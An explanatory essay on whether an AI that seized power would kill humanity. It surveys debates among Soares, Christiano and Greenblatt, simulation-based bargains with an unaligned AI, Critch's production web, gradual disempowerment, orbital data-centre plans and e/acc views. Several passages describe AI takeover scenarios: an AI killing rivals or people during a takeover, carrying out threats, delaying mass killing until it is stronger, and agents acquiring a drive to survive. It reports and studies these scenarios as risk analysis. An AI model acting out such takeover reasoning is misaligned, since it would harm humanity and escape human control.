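Even if people can't produce enough to support themselves, the AI might still want them to live. Soares acknowledges that there are still horses because some people like them. In a comment on his post, Christiano argues that an AI would need to like people only very slightly, because he thinks killing them would gain it at most a billionth more resources. Any preference about human survival, for or against, would then matter more than the resources.

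Christiano considers such a preference quite likely. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on many things they hardly care about. They protect wild places, avoid killing strangers, and respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI's values would probably be messy too, and people would be prominent in its training and history. He says he knows of no intelligent system that would reliably not care at all.

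Soares replies that the AI would have to care about people in the right way, and keep doing so after it became far more intelligent and reflected on its values. He thinks making an AI care even slightly in this sense is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved version of that thing rather than leave people as they are. He compares this to people who decide to preserve nature and then redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer, which most of the original animals might not recognise as preservation.

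Soares's argument is strong against the hope that an AI would look after people well, but weaker against the hope that it would leave them alone, which requires less understanding of what they value. Another commenter suggests that an AI might learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would avoid harming those who already did.

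A commenter on the notes about deaths after an AI takeover by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a different objection. The commenter argued that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and both cost the same, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1 per cent for apples.

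Suppose protecting people would delay each of two imaginary AIs by a year. That delay would put about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of range.

- One AI adds up the value of everything it gets, and values humanity's survival as much as a million stars. Three galaxies contain hundreds of billions of stars, so it lets people die.
- The other sets aside a billionth of its resources for humanity's survival, however rich it becomes. This comes to 20 galaxies, so it accepts the delay, and would accept one of several years.

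The first AI cares about people a great deal by everyday standards, and it still kills them. Greenblatt replied that he had the second kind of caring in mind, and that it is common in people. He says that even someone who usually tries to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Another commenter answered that this reluctance is a human failure to grasp large numbers, which a superintelligence is unlikely to share. This seems too dismissive, because many people who understand the numbers still refuse on principle to kill for gain. But nobody knows whether training would give an AI such a principle, or whether the principle would survive as the AI improved itself.

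People would also have to compete for resources with everything else the AI slightly cared about. If it gave a billionth of its resources to each of ten billion causes, it would run out after the first billion. Greenblatt also raises the practical worry that people and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that differ from everything else they are doing, though he thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might manage this better.

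### Could other possible worlds pay?

Some writers think a superintelligent AI could spare humanity in exchange for something from people it will never meet. In this kind of exchange, called acausal trade, two parties who can't communicate each work out what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. Rolf Nelson proposed a version for AI on a mailing list in 2007, and Bostrom discussed a similar idea in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

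Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, gives a detailed version that uses simulations:

1. In some possible world, a civilisation like ours builds a superintelligence that does what its designers intended, and spreads across much of the universe.
2. It runs many simulations of societies that are about to build AI. They are realistic enough that a newly powerful AI can't tell them from reality.
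3. If a simulated AI takes over and then permanently commits itself to leaving people free on Earth for at least a billion years, the civilisation gives it ten real planets.
4. If the AI harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before committing itself, it gets at most a server to run on.

An AI that takes over our world can't be sure whether it is in one of these simulations. Suppose it values planets equally and thinks the probability that it is being tested is p. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets in a simulation and loses one in reality, so mercy pays when

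10p > 1 × (1 − p)

or when p is above 1/11, about 9 per cent. An AI that mainly wants to survive would have an even stronger reason to cooperate, because in reality it would hardly miss one planet.

Soares has three main objections, which Matolcsi quotes and answers. One is that civilisations like ours may almost never succeed in controlling a superintelligence. Matolcsi says they could make up for a low success rate by running more simulations. But every simulated AI that cooperates has to be paid, so the total bill rises as well. If q is the proportion of such civilisations that succeed, and C is what mercy costs the AI, each successful civilisation must pay a total of more than

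C × (1 − q)/q

The table shows how much this is for an AI that would lose only one planet and for one that would also lose three galaxies because of a year's delay.

| Proportion that succeed | Bill if mercy costs one planet | Bill if it costs three galaxies | Share of 20 billion galaxies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half | 1 planet | 3 galaxies | 0.000000015% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 planets | 300 galaxies | 0.0000015% |
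| 1 in a million | 1 million planets | 3 million galaxies | 0.015% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion planets | 3 billion galaxies | 15% |

Humanity could therefore offer enough to make the bargain work unless success is extremely rare, and Soares thinks it may be. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A person might think humanity has a 20 per cent chance without thinking that it succeeds in 20 per cent of branches, because the outcome may already be nearly fixed but unknown. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips, it happens in about one branch in 4 × 10²². Giving up all the stars in 20 billion galaxies would then secure only about a twentieth of a star for the people in each losing branch.

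Matolcsi replies that there is no reason to count only branches that split off from today. Civilisations that diverged from ours 200 years ago, or similar ones elsewhere, could run the simulations too. This greatly weakens the objection, but makes it harder to estimate what proportion of civilisations succeed.

Soares also objects that the winners would have to guess what each losing world's AI wanted, which might be paperclips or giant gold obelisks. The simulations largely solve this problem, because the winners could learn each simulated AI's goals by watching it before rewarding it.

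Finally, Soares thinks the winners might prefer to spend their resources on their own world. They would give up more planets than they saved, which is a loss for anyone who wants as much happiness as possible across all worlds. Matolcsi answers that only a small minority would need to give up resources, and he promises to be one of them. He published the proposal partly so that a future AI might read it and take it as evidence that such people exist.

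Matolcsi lists several other ways the plan could fail. An AI might not take simulations seriously, or might consider so many possible simulators, with so many different wishes, that it ignored them all. It might want something so terrible that no decent civilisation would provide it. It might also kill a large part of humanity during the takeover, because it cared more about improving its chance of winning than about losing a few promised planets. The AI also has to bind itself and all its successors before it becomes much more intelligent, which means solving an alignment problem of its own.

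Christiano mentions a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds. An AI might reason that distant agents who think as it does will probably make the same choice, so its own kindness would be evidence of theirs. Soares says this has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. Greenblatt, in his comments on the Redwood Research post, is much more hopeful about such bargains in general. He gives a 75 per cent chance that they would make it worthwhile for AIs to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive, if the AIs care about such deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

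These arguments give even an indifferent AI a selfish reason to spare humans, so they can't all be dismissed as wishful thinking. But each depends on how an unfamiliar mind would reason about worlds it can't observe, and nobody can test that in advance.

### Would curiosity or caution protect people?

An indifferent AI might find people useful to study. In the discussion of Soares's post, the researcher Carl Shulman says that people might be valuable for science and trade, and that the AI would be uncertain how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. For example, an AI that expected to meet aliens might want to know how intelligent life evolves and builds machines. It might also worry that aliens would refuse to deal with an AI that had destroyed its makers. Killing everyone can't be undone, which is a stronger reason to spare them if doing so takes few resources.

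Neither motive might be enough to keep people alive, because a record of humanity might satisfy both. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. A stored copy takes less energy than a living person and can't cause trouble. One commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that copies would also appeal to more buyers, since an AI could later rebuild the people for any alien who wanted the originals. Copies would be unsuitable only for buyers who insisted on an uninterrupted human civilisation.

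Greenblatt agrees that a person who survives only as a copy nobody ever runs is effectively dead. But he expects that an AI that made copies would probably run them, because that would take very little of its resources. Many people would still regard living on only as a running copy as death, or as something worse. Curiosity and caution are therefore better reasons for an AI to keep an archive than to keep Earth habitable.

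### Reasons to kill people anyway

An AI might still kill people to remove possible rivals. A tiny preference for human survival would not prevent this, because the AI would weigh it against a risk to everything it had. Christiano thinks a weak AI might also carry out threats to make people surrender.

Greenblatt guesses that killing connected with the takeover would claim about a quarter of humanity on average, partly because human coups usually kill only a small fraction of the population. Critics replied that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule or trading partners abroad, while an AI with its own robots would need neither. This is a fair objection, but Greenblatt also points out that mass killing can provoke resistance, so an AI that was steadily gaining power might do better to wait.

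The AI might also have preferences about Earth or its inhabitants that it could not act on without killing everyone. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Another AI might dislike people. The argument that an AI could satisfy small preferences using few resources applies equally to harmful ones. A commenter lists several things an AI might want to do with Earth other than preserve it, such as making it beautiful or filling it with intelligent life, and many of these could kill everyone. Greenblatt considers this less of a danger, because an AI could satisfy most such wishes and still keep people alive elsewhere.

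### How likely is death after a takeover?

Several of these writers have put numbers on their views. The numbers are personal judgements, not measurements, and they answer slightly different questions.

Greenblatt's Redwood Research post gives the most detailed estimate. He uses "takeover" to mean that AIs acting against their developers' intentions seize practically all power, and "extinction" to mean that every human is dead within 300 years as a result. He counts a person as dead if the AI changes them into someone very different without their consent, but not if they agree to become an upload.

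For deaths from industrial expansion, he reasons roughly as follows. There is an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80 per cent chance that a small motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about a 70 per cent chance that people are safe from the construction. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that construction kills a large share of humanity at 25 per cent, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15 per cent. He adds 4 per cent for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and 5 per cent for the takeover itself. This brings the chance of extinction to roughly 25 per cent. In the remaining cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average comes to

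0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of humanity.

His estimates have moved in both directions. The table lists them with the others.

| Who | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, commenting on Soares's post | AI takeover | About 50% that billions die |
| Greenblatt, in the same discussion | Takeover by misaligned AI | 50% that more than 99% of people die; 33% that everyone dies |
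| Greenblatt, in a later edit | Same | Perhaps 40% that more than half die; 20% that more than 99% die |
| Greenblatt's post on fatalities | Same | Half of humanity dies on average; 25% that everyone dies |
| Greenblatt, commenting on that post | Same | 35% that industrial expansion kills more than half; 25% for something like extinction |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as Matolcsi reports their view | None stated | Over 90% that AI kills today's children |

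Christiano's 50 per cent figure covers more than side-effect extinction. He considers it possible that an AI with no interest in people would kill them while gathering resources, but less likely than war between AIs, killing during a takeover, or an AI with preferences that people could not survive. By contrast, Greenblatt's last revision raised his estimate for industrial expansion in particular.

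The gap between Greenblatt and his critics comes mostly from one number. A commenter on his post gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would have even a small reason to keep people alive. Putting 15 per cent into Greenblatt's calculation in place of 85, and leaving the rest of it alone, gives

0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12

This would raise the chance of mass death from construction from about 30 per cent to almost 90, before his later adjustments. Greenblatt later became less sure of this number, and gave about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough, apart from any bargain, to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources on human survival. A ten-billionth of the reachable galaxies is two. If each year of delay loses three galaxies, giving up two would allow a delay of about eight months.

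Despite the 90 per cent figure, Soares says he can't confidently rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo, or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He has thought little about such outcomes because he cares much more about losing the rest of the universe.

Greenblatt agrees that the exact figure should make little difference to what people do, since they would lose control of the future even if they survived. Shulman thinks it matters a great deal, because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argues that a warning that everyone will almost certainly die therefore needs good evidence, and compares such a warning to a climate activist's claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denies misleading people and says his post addressed only what an AI would do if it were completely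 indifferent to humans.

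## Could companies and states cause the same outcome without an AI takeover?

Construction could in principle make Earth uninhabitable even if every AI obeyed its owner. If the owners were competing companies and governments, each would gain from faster growth, while the heat and pollution from its factories would affect everyone. People would still give the AIs their orders, but nobody would decide the total amount of industry.

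### A game with two players

Suppose countries A and B each have an AI-run industry and choose whether to limit it or let it grow. A country that lets its industry grow gains 3 points but causes 4 points of damage, which the two countries share equally. The table shows what each country gains or loses.

| | B limits its industry | B grows |
|---|---|---|
| A limits its industry | A 0, B 0 | A −2, B 1 |
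| A grows | A 1, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

Whatever B does, A ends up one point better off by growing, and the same is true for B. So both grow and each loses a point, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Enforceable limits change the result. If a treaty fines a country 2 points for growing, A gets −1 if it grows while B holds back and −3 if both grow. A then does better by limiting its industry whatever B does, and any fine above 1 point would have the same effect. But someone has to measure each country's industry and collect the fine. Measuring might be fairly easy, because satellites can detect the heat from large factories, but it might be hard to collect a fine from the country with the strongest army.

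Restraint is harder with more countries. If each country's growth causes 4 points of damage, shared equally among ten countries, a country suffers only 0.4 points from its own growth and gains a net 2.6 by growing. If all ten grow, each still ends up with −1. The fine would have to be above 2.6 points to deter a country from growing.

The game is different if growth by both countries would kill everyone. Suppose that outcome is worth −100 to each. If A expects B to grow, A now does better to hold back and accept −2. Owners who understood the danger would have a strong reason not to cross the lethal limit together, so competition alone doesn't explain extinction. They might still cross it if they misjudged where it was, or thought that defeat by a rival would be as bad as death. They might also accept small risks too often. If each doubling of industry carried a 2 per cent risk of an unforeseen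 disaster, ten doublings would carry a risk of about 18 per cent. Another possibility is that people would no longer make the important decisions, even though no AI had seized power.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes how people could lose control of the economy in this way:

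1. Companies use AI software to advise their managers, and then to replace them. Companies that don't automate fall behind.
2. The most automated companies, in fields such as mining, construction and electricity, trade more and more with one another. Robots replace their remaining workers. Critch calls this network a "production web", because it can run without anything from companies outside it.
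3. The companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can persuade a court that they do any harm. They also make deals too quickly for regulators to follow.
4. People eventually agree that the companies are a threat. By then, they depend on them for basic needs and can't shut down their well-defended factories.
5. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

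Critch's story ends the same way whether companies automate managers or engineers first. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. In one version of the story, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules too, or lose influence. Fixing or closing one dangerous company would achieve little, because a competitor would take its place. Critch thinks governments would also have to reduce the pressure to compete, though he says nobody has worked out how much pressure would be tolerable.

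He also describes a much faster version, in which automated organisations cover Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day. At that rate, the number of factories would double about every nine hours, but the evidence on self-replicating industry supports a doubling time of one to several years.

One reviewer of Critch's post objects that the companies it describes are too efficient. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes refuse to accept a change. Inefficiency and customer resistance would probably slow the process, but they would stop it only if efficient companies never gained a lasting advantage.

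A more serious difficulty is that shareholders need farmland too, so a company's AI that really did what they wanted would not starve them. The companies in Critch's story have goals that emerged from training and that nobody fully understands, so they aren't really obedient. This makes his story closer to a slow takeover by many AIs than to a race between human owners. He also lists oxygen alongside farmland among the lost resources, though oxygen would last far longer.

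### How people could lose influence over production

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its user asked. They start by explaining why today's economy serves people. Companies make bread because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because someone needs their labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for work.

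If AI did nearly all the work, companies would stop paying most wages. Unless people got money in some other way, they would lose most of their influence over what companies made. No company would have to intend this. Each would replace workers because its competitors were doing so, and would then sell to whoever had money, including other automated companies.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich, perhaps through shares or state payments, but control a shrinking part of a growing economy. Most economic activity might eventually be building computers for purposes unrelated to people. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

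People could lose farmland in an ordinary market. By a rough calculation, solar panels covering a third of an average hectare would produce about 1.1 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth $54,000 at five cents each. The same hectare might grow 3.5 tonnes of wheat, enough to feed 16 people and worth less than $1,000. To match the income from the panels, before installation costs, those 16 people would each have to pay over $3,000 a year for grain. Billions of people now live on less than that. Most farmland has no solar panels today because people need only a limited amount of electricity. If AI companies could profitably use any amount, that limit would disappear.

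### Would voters and owners protect their habitat?

People who still had property and votes could refuse to let this happen. They already resist much smaller intrusions. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites* reports that American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections. Governments have also enforced limits on a global danger. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries outside the agreement.

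Kulveit and colleagues reply that votes and state payments might not protect people for long. Governments now need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. A government that got its money from AI companies and used AI soldiers and officials would need them much less. They compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their people. If citizens also depended on state payments, the government would have power over them, and they would no longer have similar leverage in return.

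Countries would also face the greatest pressure while their industries were still on Earth and restraint was most expensive. Reducing greenhouse gases has been much harder than protecting the ozone layer, partly because it requires changes to far more of the economy.

However, this argument supports a loss of influence better than it supports extinction. Kulveit and colleagues say extinction is plausible because human flourishing requires substantial resources. But survival requires far fewer. If even a few thousand people still controlled valuable property, they could pay for sealed habitats and food grown under lamps. Everyone would die only if those people also lost their property, or if the machines they relied on stopped serving them. The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume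 uninterrupted technological progress.

### When a small lead decides who wins

Competition between AIs that had escaped human control would be more dangerous, because none of them would need a habitat. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says such a conflict is more likely to kill humans than an AI's indifference is, because a lead of a few days could decide who wins.

How much a few days matter depends on how fast industry grows. The table shows how far ahead a three-day lead would put one of two otherwise equal rivals.

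| Doubling time | Size of the leader's industry compared with its rival's |
|---|---:|
| One year | 0.6% larger |
| One month | 7% larger |
| One week | 35% larger |
| One day | 8 times as large |

A lead of days could therefore decide a war if industry doubled every week, or if both sides were racing to build the same decisive weapon. It would matter much less if industry doubled every year. But protecting people would probably slow an AI's growth for years, as well as delay its start. If one AI's industry doubled every 12 months and a more careful rival's every 14, the careful AI would have only 37 per cent as much industry as the other after ten years.

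Soares replies that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. That would shorten the period in which competition endangers people, but the winner would be an AI with no interest in them. Christiano's argument applies best if several AIs have similar power for long enough to build large industries.

### What companies had planned by late 2026

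Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has the best-known plan for large-scale computing in space. In February 2026 it acquired his AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Scientific American put the reported value of the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

On 30 January, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the project as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". SpaceX also asked to be exempted from the usual deadlines and from posting a financial bond.

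The FCC approved the project, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX must deploy one satellite by 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. TechRadar reports in *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* that the approval covers only certain radio links, and that SpaceX must provide more information about debris before using some of the higher orbits. About 17,000 satellites now operate in orbit.

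Amazon, which has its own satellite business, opposed SpaceX's application and called it a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society also objected.

Musk's public statements go much further than the application. Cosmic Log's *Elon Musk lays out a new vision as SpaceX acquires xAI* (2026) quotes his post about the merger, in which he proposed building satellites on the Moon and launching them with a mass driver. He said this could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year and use "a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power". He also wrote of "self-growing bases" on the Moon and, Fortune (2026) reports, of making "a sentient sun".

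Google announced its own project, Suncatcher, in November 2025. Its satellites would carry Google's AI chips, fly close together and exchange data by laser.

| How far it has got | Examples |
|---|---|
| Launched | Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia AI chip; 12 Chinese computing satellites, which have run a language model |
| Under construction | Two SpaceX factories for its Starship rocket |
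| Filed and approved | Radio links for up to a million Starmind satellites |
| Announced | Google's Suncatcher; SpaceX's aim of launching its first AI satellites as early as 2028 |
| Merely said | Satellite factories on the Moon, a lunar mass driver and self-growing bases |

Plans for robots that build robots are also at an early stage. In 2025 the American companies Figure and Apptronik both said they intended to use their humanoid robots to build more of them. Assembling robots from supplied components is only a small part of self-replication.

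### Will data centres move to space?

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) concludes that orbital data centres could become competitive if rockets get much cheaper. Their main attraction is sunlight. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a solar panel produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. The table gives Forethought's estimates of the five-year cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, each of which includes $25.6 billion for computer hardware.

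| Location | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, at $250 per kilogram launched | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, at $100 per kilogram and with lighter equipment | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, at $50 per kilogram and with much lighter equipment | $30.3 billion |

Launches now cost about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought estimates that Starship could lower this to $93 if SpaceX flew each booster and upper stage ten times. In early 2026, SpaceX had not recovered an upper stage for reuse. By late November, the Los Angeles Times reported, it had caught one with the arms of its launch tower, though the booster from the same mission had exploded.

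Forethought thinks heat is a smaller obstacle to orbital data centres than many people suppose. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, called orbiting computers "little volcanoes of servers" in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). Forethought calculates that lightweight radiators could cool them for 2 to 5 per cent of the total cost, but nobody has flown such radiators at the necessary scale. Forethought is more worried about repairs. If 9 per cent of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, a data centre would lose 38 per cent of its computing power in five years. Slow connections between satellites would also make it hard to train large AI models in orbit, though the satellites could still run them.

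Forethought expects orbital data centres to provide little of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks they could account for much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s. A reader commenting on *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* says its assumptions about satellite costs and the useful life of hardware favour orbit too much. The consultancy BCG estimates that orbital data centres would now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on Earth, and considers them unlikely to become competitive. Forethought's forecast assumes that AI doesn't transform the economy first, so it doesn't cover the self-replicating industry in the extinction argument.

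### How far are these plans from a dangerous scale?

According to DFJ Growth's *xAI joins SpaceX to Accelerate Humanity's Future*, launching a million tons of satellites a year could add about 100 gigawatts of AI computing. This would take 5,000 Starship flights a year at 200 tons each, but American regulators currently allow 145. The estimate also assumes about 100 watts per kilogram. Forethought's slower scenario, in which 1,095 launches put four gigawatts into orbit, implies about 24 watts per kilogram.

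The table compares these plans with the Sun's output and with the 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts of industrial heat that might start a runaway greenhouse effect.

| | Power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output | Share of the heat limit | Doublings to reach the Sun's output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forethought's slower scenario, 2031 | 4 × 10⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00002% | 56 |
| One year of SpaceX launches from Earth, as planned | 1 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0005% | 52 |
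| All human energy use today | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.09% | 44 |
| One year of Musk's lunar production, at the upper figure | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 5% | 39 |

The heat-limit column gives only a sense of scale, because most of the satellites' heat would miss Earth. From 550 kilometres up, Earth fills about 30 per cent of the sky, so a satellite that radiated evenly in all directions would send about that share of its heat towards the planet. Satellites in deep space would send almost none.

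At 100 watts per kilogram, the 1,000 terawatts of satellites in Musk's lunar figure would weigh ten billion tonnes, about a tenth of all the material people now extract in a year. If factories on the Moon made that many satellites every year and none wore out, it would still take 3.8 billion years to capture 1 per cent of the Sun's output. Reaching a "non-trivial percentage" on a timescale that matters to people would require production to keep growing, probably through factories that build more factories.

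### What space law limits

The main treaty on space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China, Russia and more than 100 other countries have joined. It has no limit on the number of satellites, the energy they collect or the sunlight they block. Several of its rules do affect large projects:

- No country may claim the Moon or any other part of space as its territory. Lawyers disagree about how far this restricts mining. An American law of 2015 lets citizens own the resources they extract, and a few other countries have similar laws.
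- Governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. A company can't escape all law by moving its computers into orbit, though it might look for a country with looser rules, as in Critch's story.
- Countries must pay "due regard" to one another's interests and avoid harmful contamination. The treaty also tells them to avoid damaging Earth's environment by bringing in material from space, but darkness and heat from a swarm don't fit that description.

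The Liability Convention of 1972 makes a country pay for damage that its space objects cause on Earth, such as when a satellite falls on a house, but nobody could claim compensation after extinction. Another treaty, from 1977, bans countries from altering the environment of Earth or space for military or other hostile uses against one another, so it would not cover a swarm that darkened Earth as a side effect.

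There are also gaps between the responsibilities of national regulators. When astronomers and others raised the environmental effects of Starmind, the FCC answered that these were outside its jurisdiction, according to Marcia Smith. American launch regulators do consider the environment, but Forethought notes that the president issued two orders in 2025 telling agencies to speed up or remove such reviews. Nobody has the job of adding up the heat or shade from every country's projects and refusing permission when the total gets too high. A new treaty could create that job, but it would also need penalties for countries that left, unlike the Outer Space Treaty, which any member can leave with a year's notice.

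## Do effective accelerationists dismiss this outcome or accept it?

Effective accelerationists oppose most of the limits that might stop companies and countries from overheating or darkening Earth. Some say there is no real danger, others say that machines may replace people and that this is no cause for worry, and the movement's founder says both.

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the launch of e/acc to May 2022, when an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in a tweet. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs Extropic, which designs AI chips. The name e/acc plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much AI safety work.

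### The "will of the universe"

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, presents the movement's principles as an argument from physics:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, or roughly speaking disorder. Jezos and Bayeslord take this idea from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls it dissipative adaptation.
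2. Things that copy themselves capture more energy, so life and evolution follow from the same tendency.
3. Intelligence speeds this up, because it finds patterns that lead to new resources.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many people. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, which directs energy towards the growth of civilisation.
5. People should help this process along, and so follow the "will of the universe".

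The first four steps describe how the world works, and the last tells people what to do.

Jezos and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence doesn't have to run on living cells. They want intelligence to spread to the stars, which they think will require other materials, and they point out that most free energy lies beyond Earth. They compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that humans would never have evolved if each of our ancestral species had feared its own offshoots.

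None of these writings calls for anyone's death or discusses an AI that kills people while building something. The bluntest statement that e/acc would welcome this outcome comes from a critic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024) says that a true accelerationist who heard that AIs had inadvertently killed humanity while building a Dyson sphere would say "so much the better!" The essay presents this as an implication of the philosophy and doesn't attribute it to any accelerationist. It also says that most people who use the label are simply optimistic about technology and expect AI to remain a tool for humanity.

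Even Verdon's own posts should be read with some caution. One of them, quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), says that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". In a long interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for the podcast Manifold in mid-2026, Verdon said that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character" who took an extreme position to counter the pessimism Verdon found in the San Francisco Bay Area. The interview is therefore better evidence of what he believes.

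### Reasons to dismiss the danger

The argument that the solar system is large enough for everyone shows that an AI could spare Earth while giving up little, but not that it would have a motive to do so. Jezos and Bayeslord mention the energy beyond Earth as a reason to capture it, which doesn't imply that whoever captures it would leave Earth's share alone.

Verdon emphasizes markets more. He told Hsu that capitalism turns self-interest into a kind of "emergent altruism", because people and companies prosper by being useful to one another, and he thinks capitalism could align people with machines too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the movement's most prominent ally, also wants the free market to determine the future of AI, which he discusses with a colleague in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023).

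But markets protect people only while they have money and courts to enforce their rights, and companies don't pay for heating the planet unless someone taxes them. And if Verdon is right that capitalism is an intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow, it supports people only while they contribute to that growth.

Verdon also says that today's AI systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence". He compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories. A system starts up, reads its notes, does some work and shuts down. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because the hero uses his notes and tattoos to track down and kill a man. An AI could similarly pursue a long construction project through a series of short sessions, each picking up where the last one stopped.

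Verdon accepts that machines might later want to survive. His theory even predicts it, because he thinks every system that lasts does so by seeking its own persistence. If companies build millions of AI agents and keep the ones that last, some may acquire the drive to survive that he says they lack.

Andreessen's version is more sweeping. His June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", as AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) reports. He argues that AI, unlike animals, didn't evolve to compete for survival. This is a good objection to stories in which machines kill out of hatred or fear, but extinction as a side effect of construction requires neither motive.

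Andreessen's second essay of that year shows how someone could reach a lethal result without wanting to. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he proposes raising everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiplying it by a thousand. Americans use about 10,000 watts each, so for eight billion people this comes to

8 × 10⁹ × 10⁴ W × 1,000 = 8 × 10¹⁶ W

Andreessen writes that the machines work for us, and nothing suggests he wants to harm anyone. But if nuclear power on Earth supplied all the energy in his target, it would release more than three times the 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts of heat that might start a runaway greenhouse effect. Solar panels on every square metre of land would supply less than a tenth of that energy. To reach his target safely, people would have to use most of the energy away from Earth.

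### Does fear bring about what it fears?

Verdon's favourite argument is that people obsessed with AI doom make it more likely. He calls this "hyperstition", a word from the circle around the philosopher Nick Land for a belief that makes itself come true. He says brains predict the future and then steer towards what they predict, much as a driver drifts towards whatever they look at. His example is researchers who worry about dangerous viruses, make some to study them, and let one escape.

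Some of this is plausible. A company that tests its AI for hacking ability may train a better hacker. A movement that threatens to destroy machines might give them a reason to attack first, if they wanted to survive. Verdon also says that writers who feared human-level AI helped start the race to build it by describing it so vividly that the heads of AI companies saw it as a potential product.

If industry on Earth gives off more waste heat than the planet can radiate, the oceans will warm whether or not people worry about it. But people are more likely to stop in time if they are worried. Worry about the ozone layer, for example, led governments to protect it.

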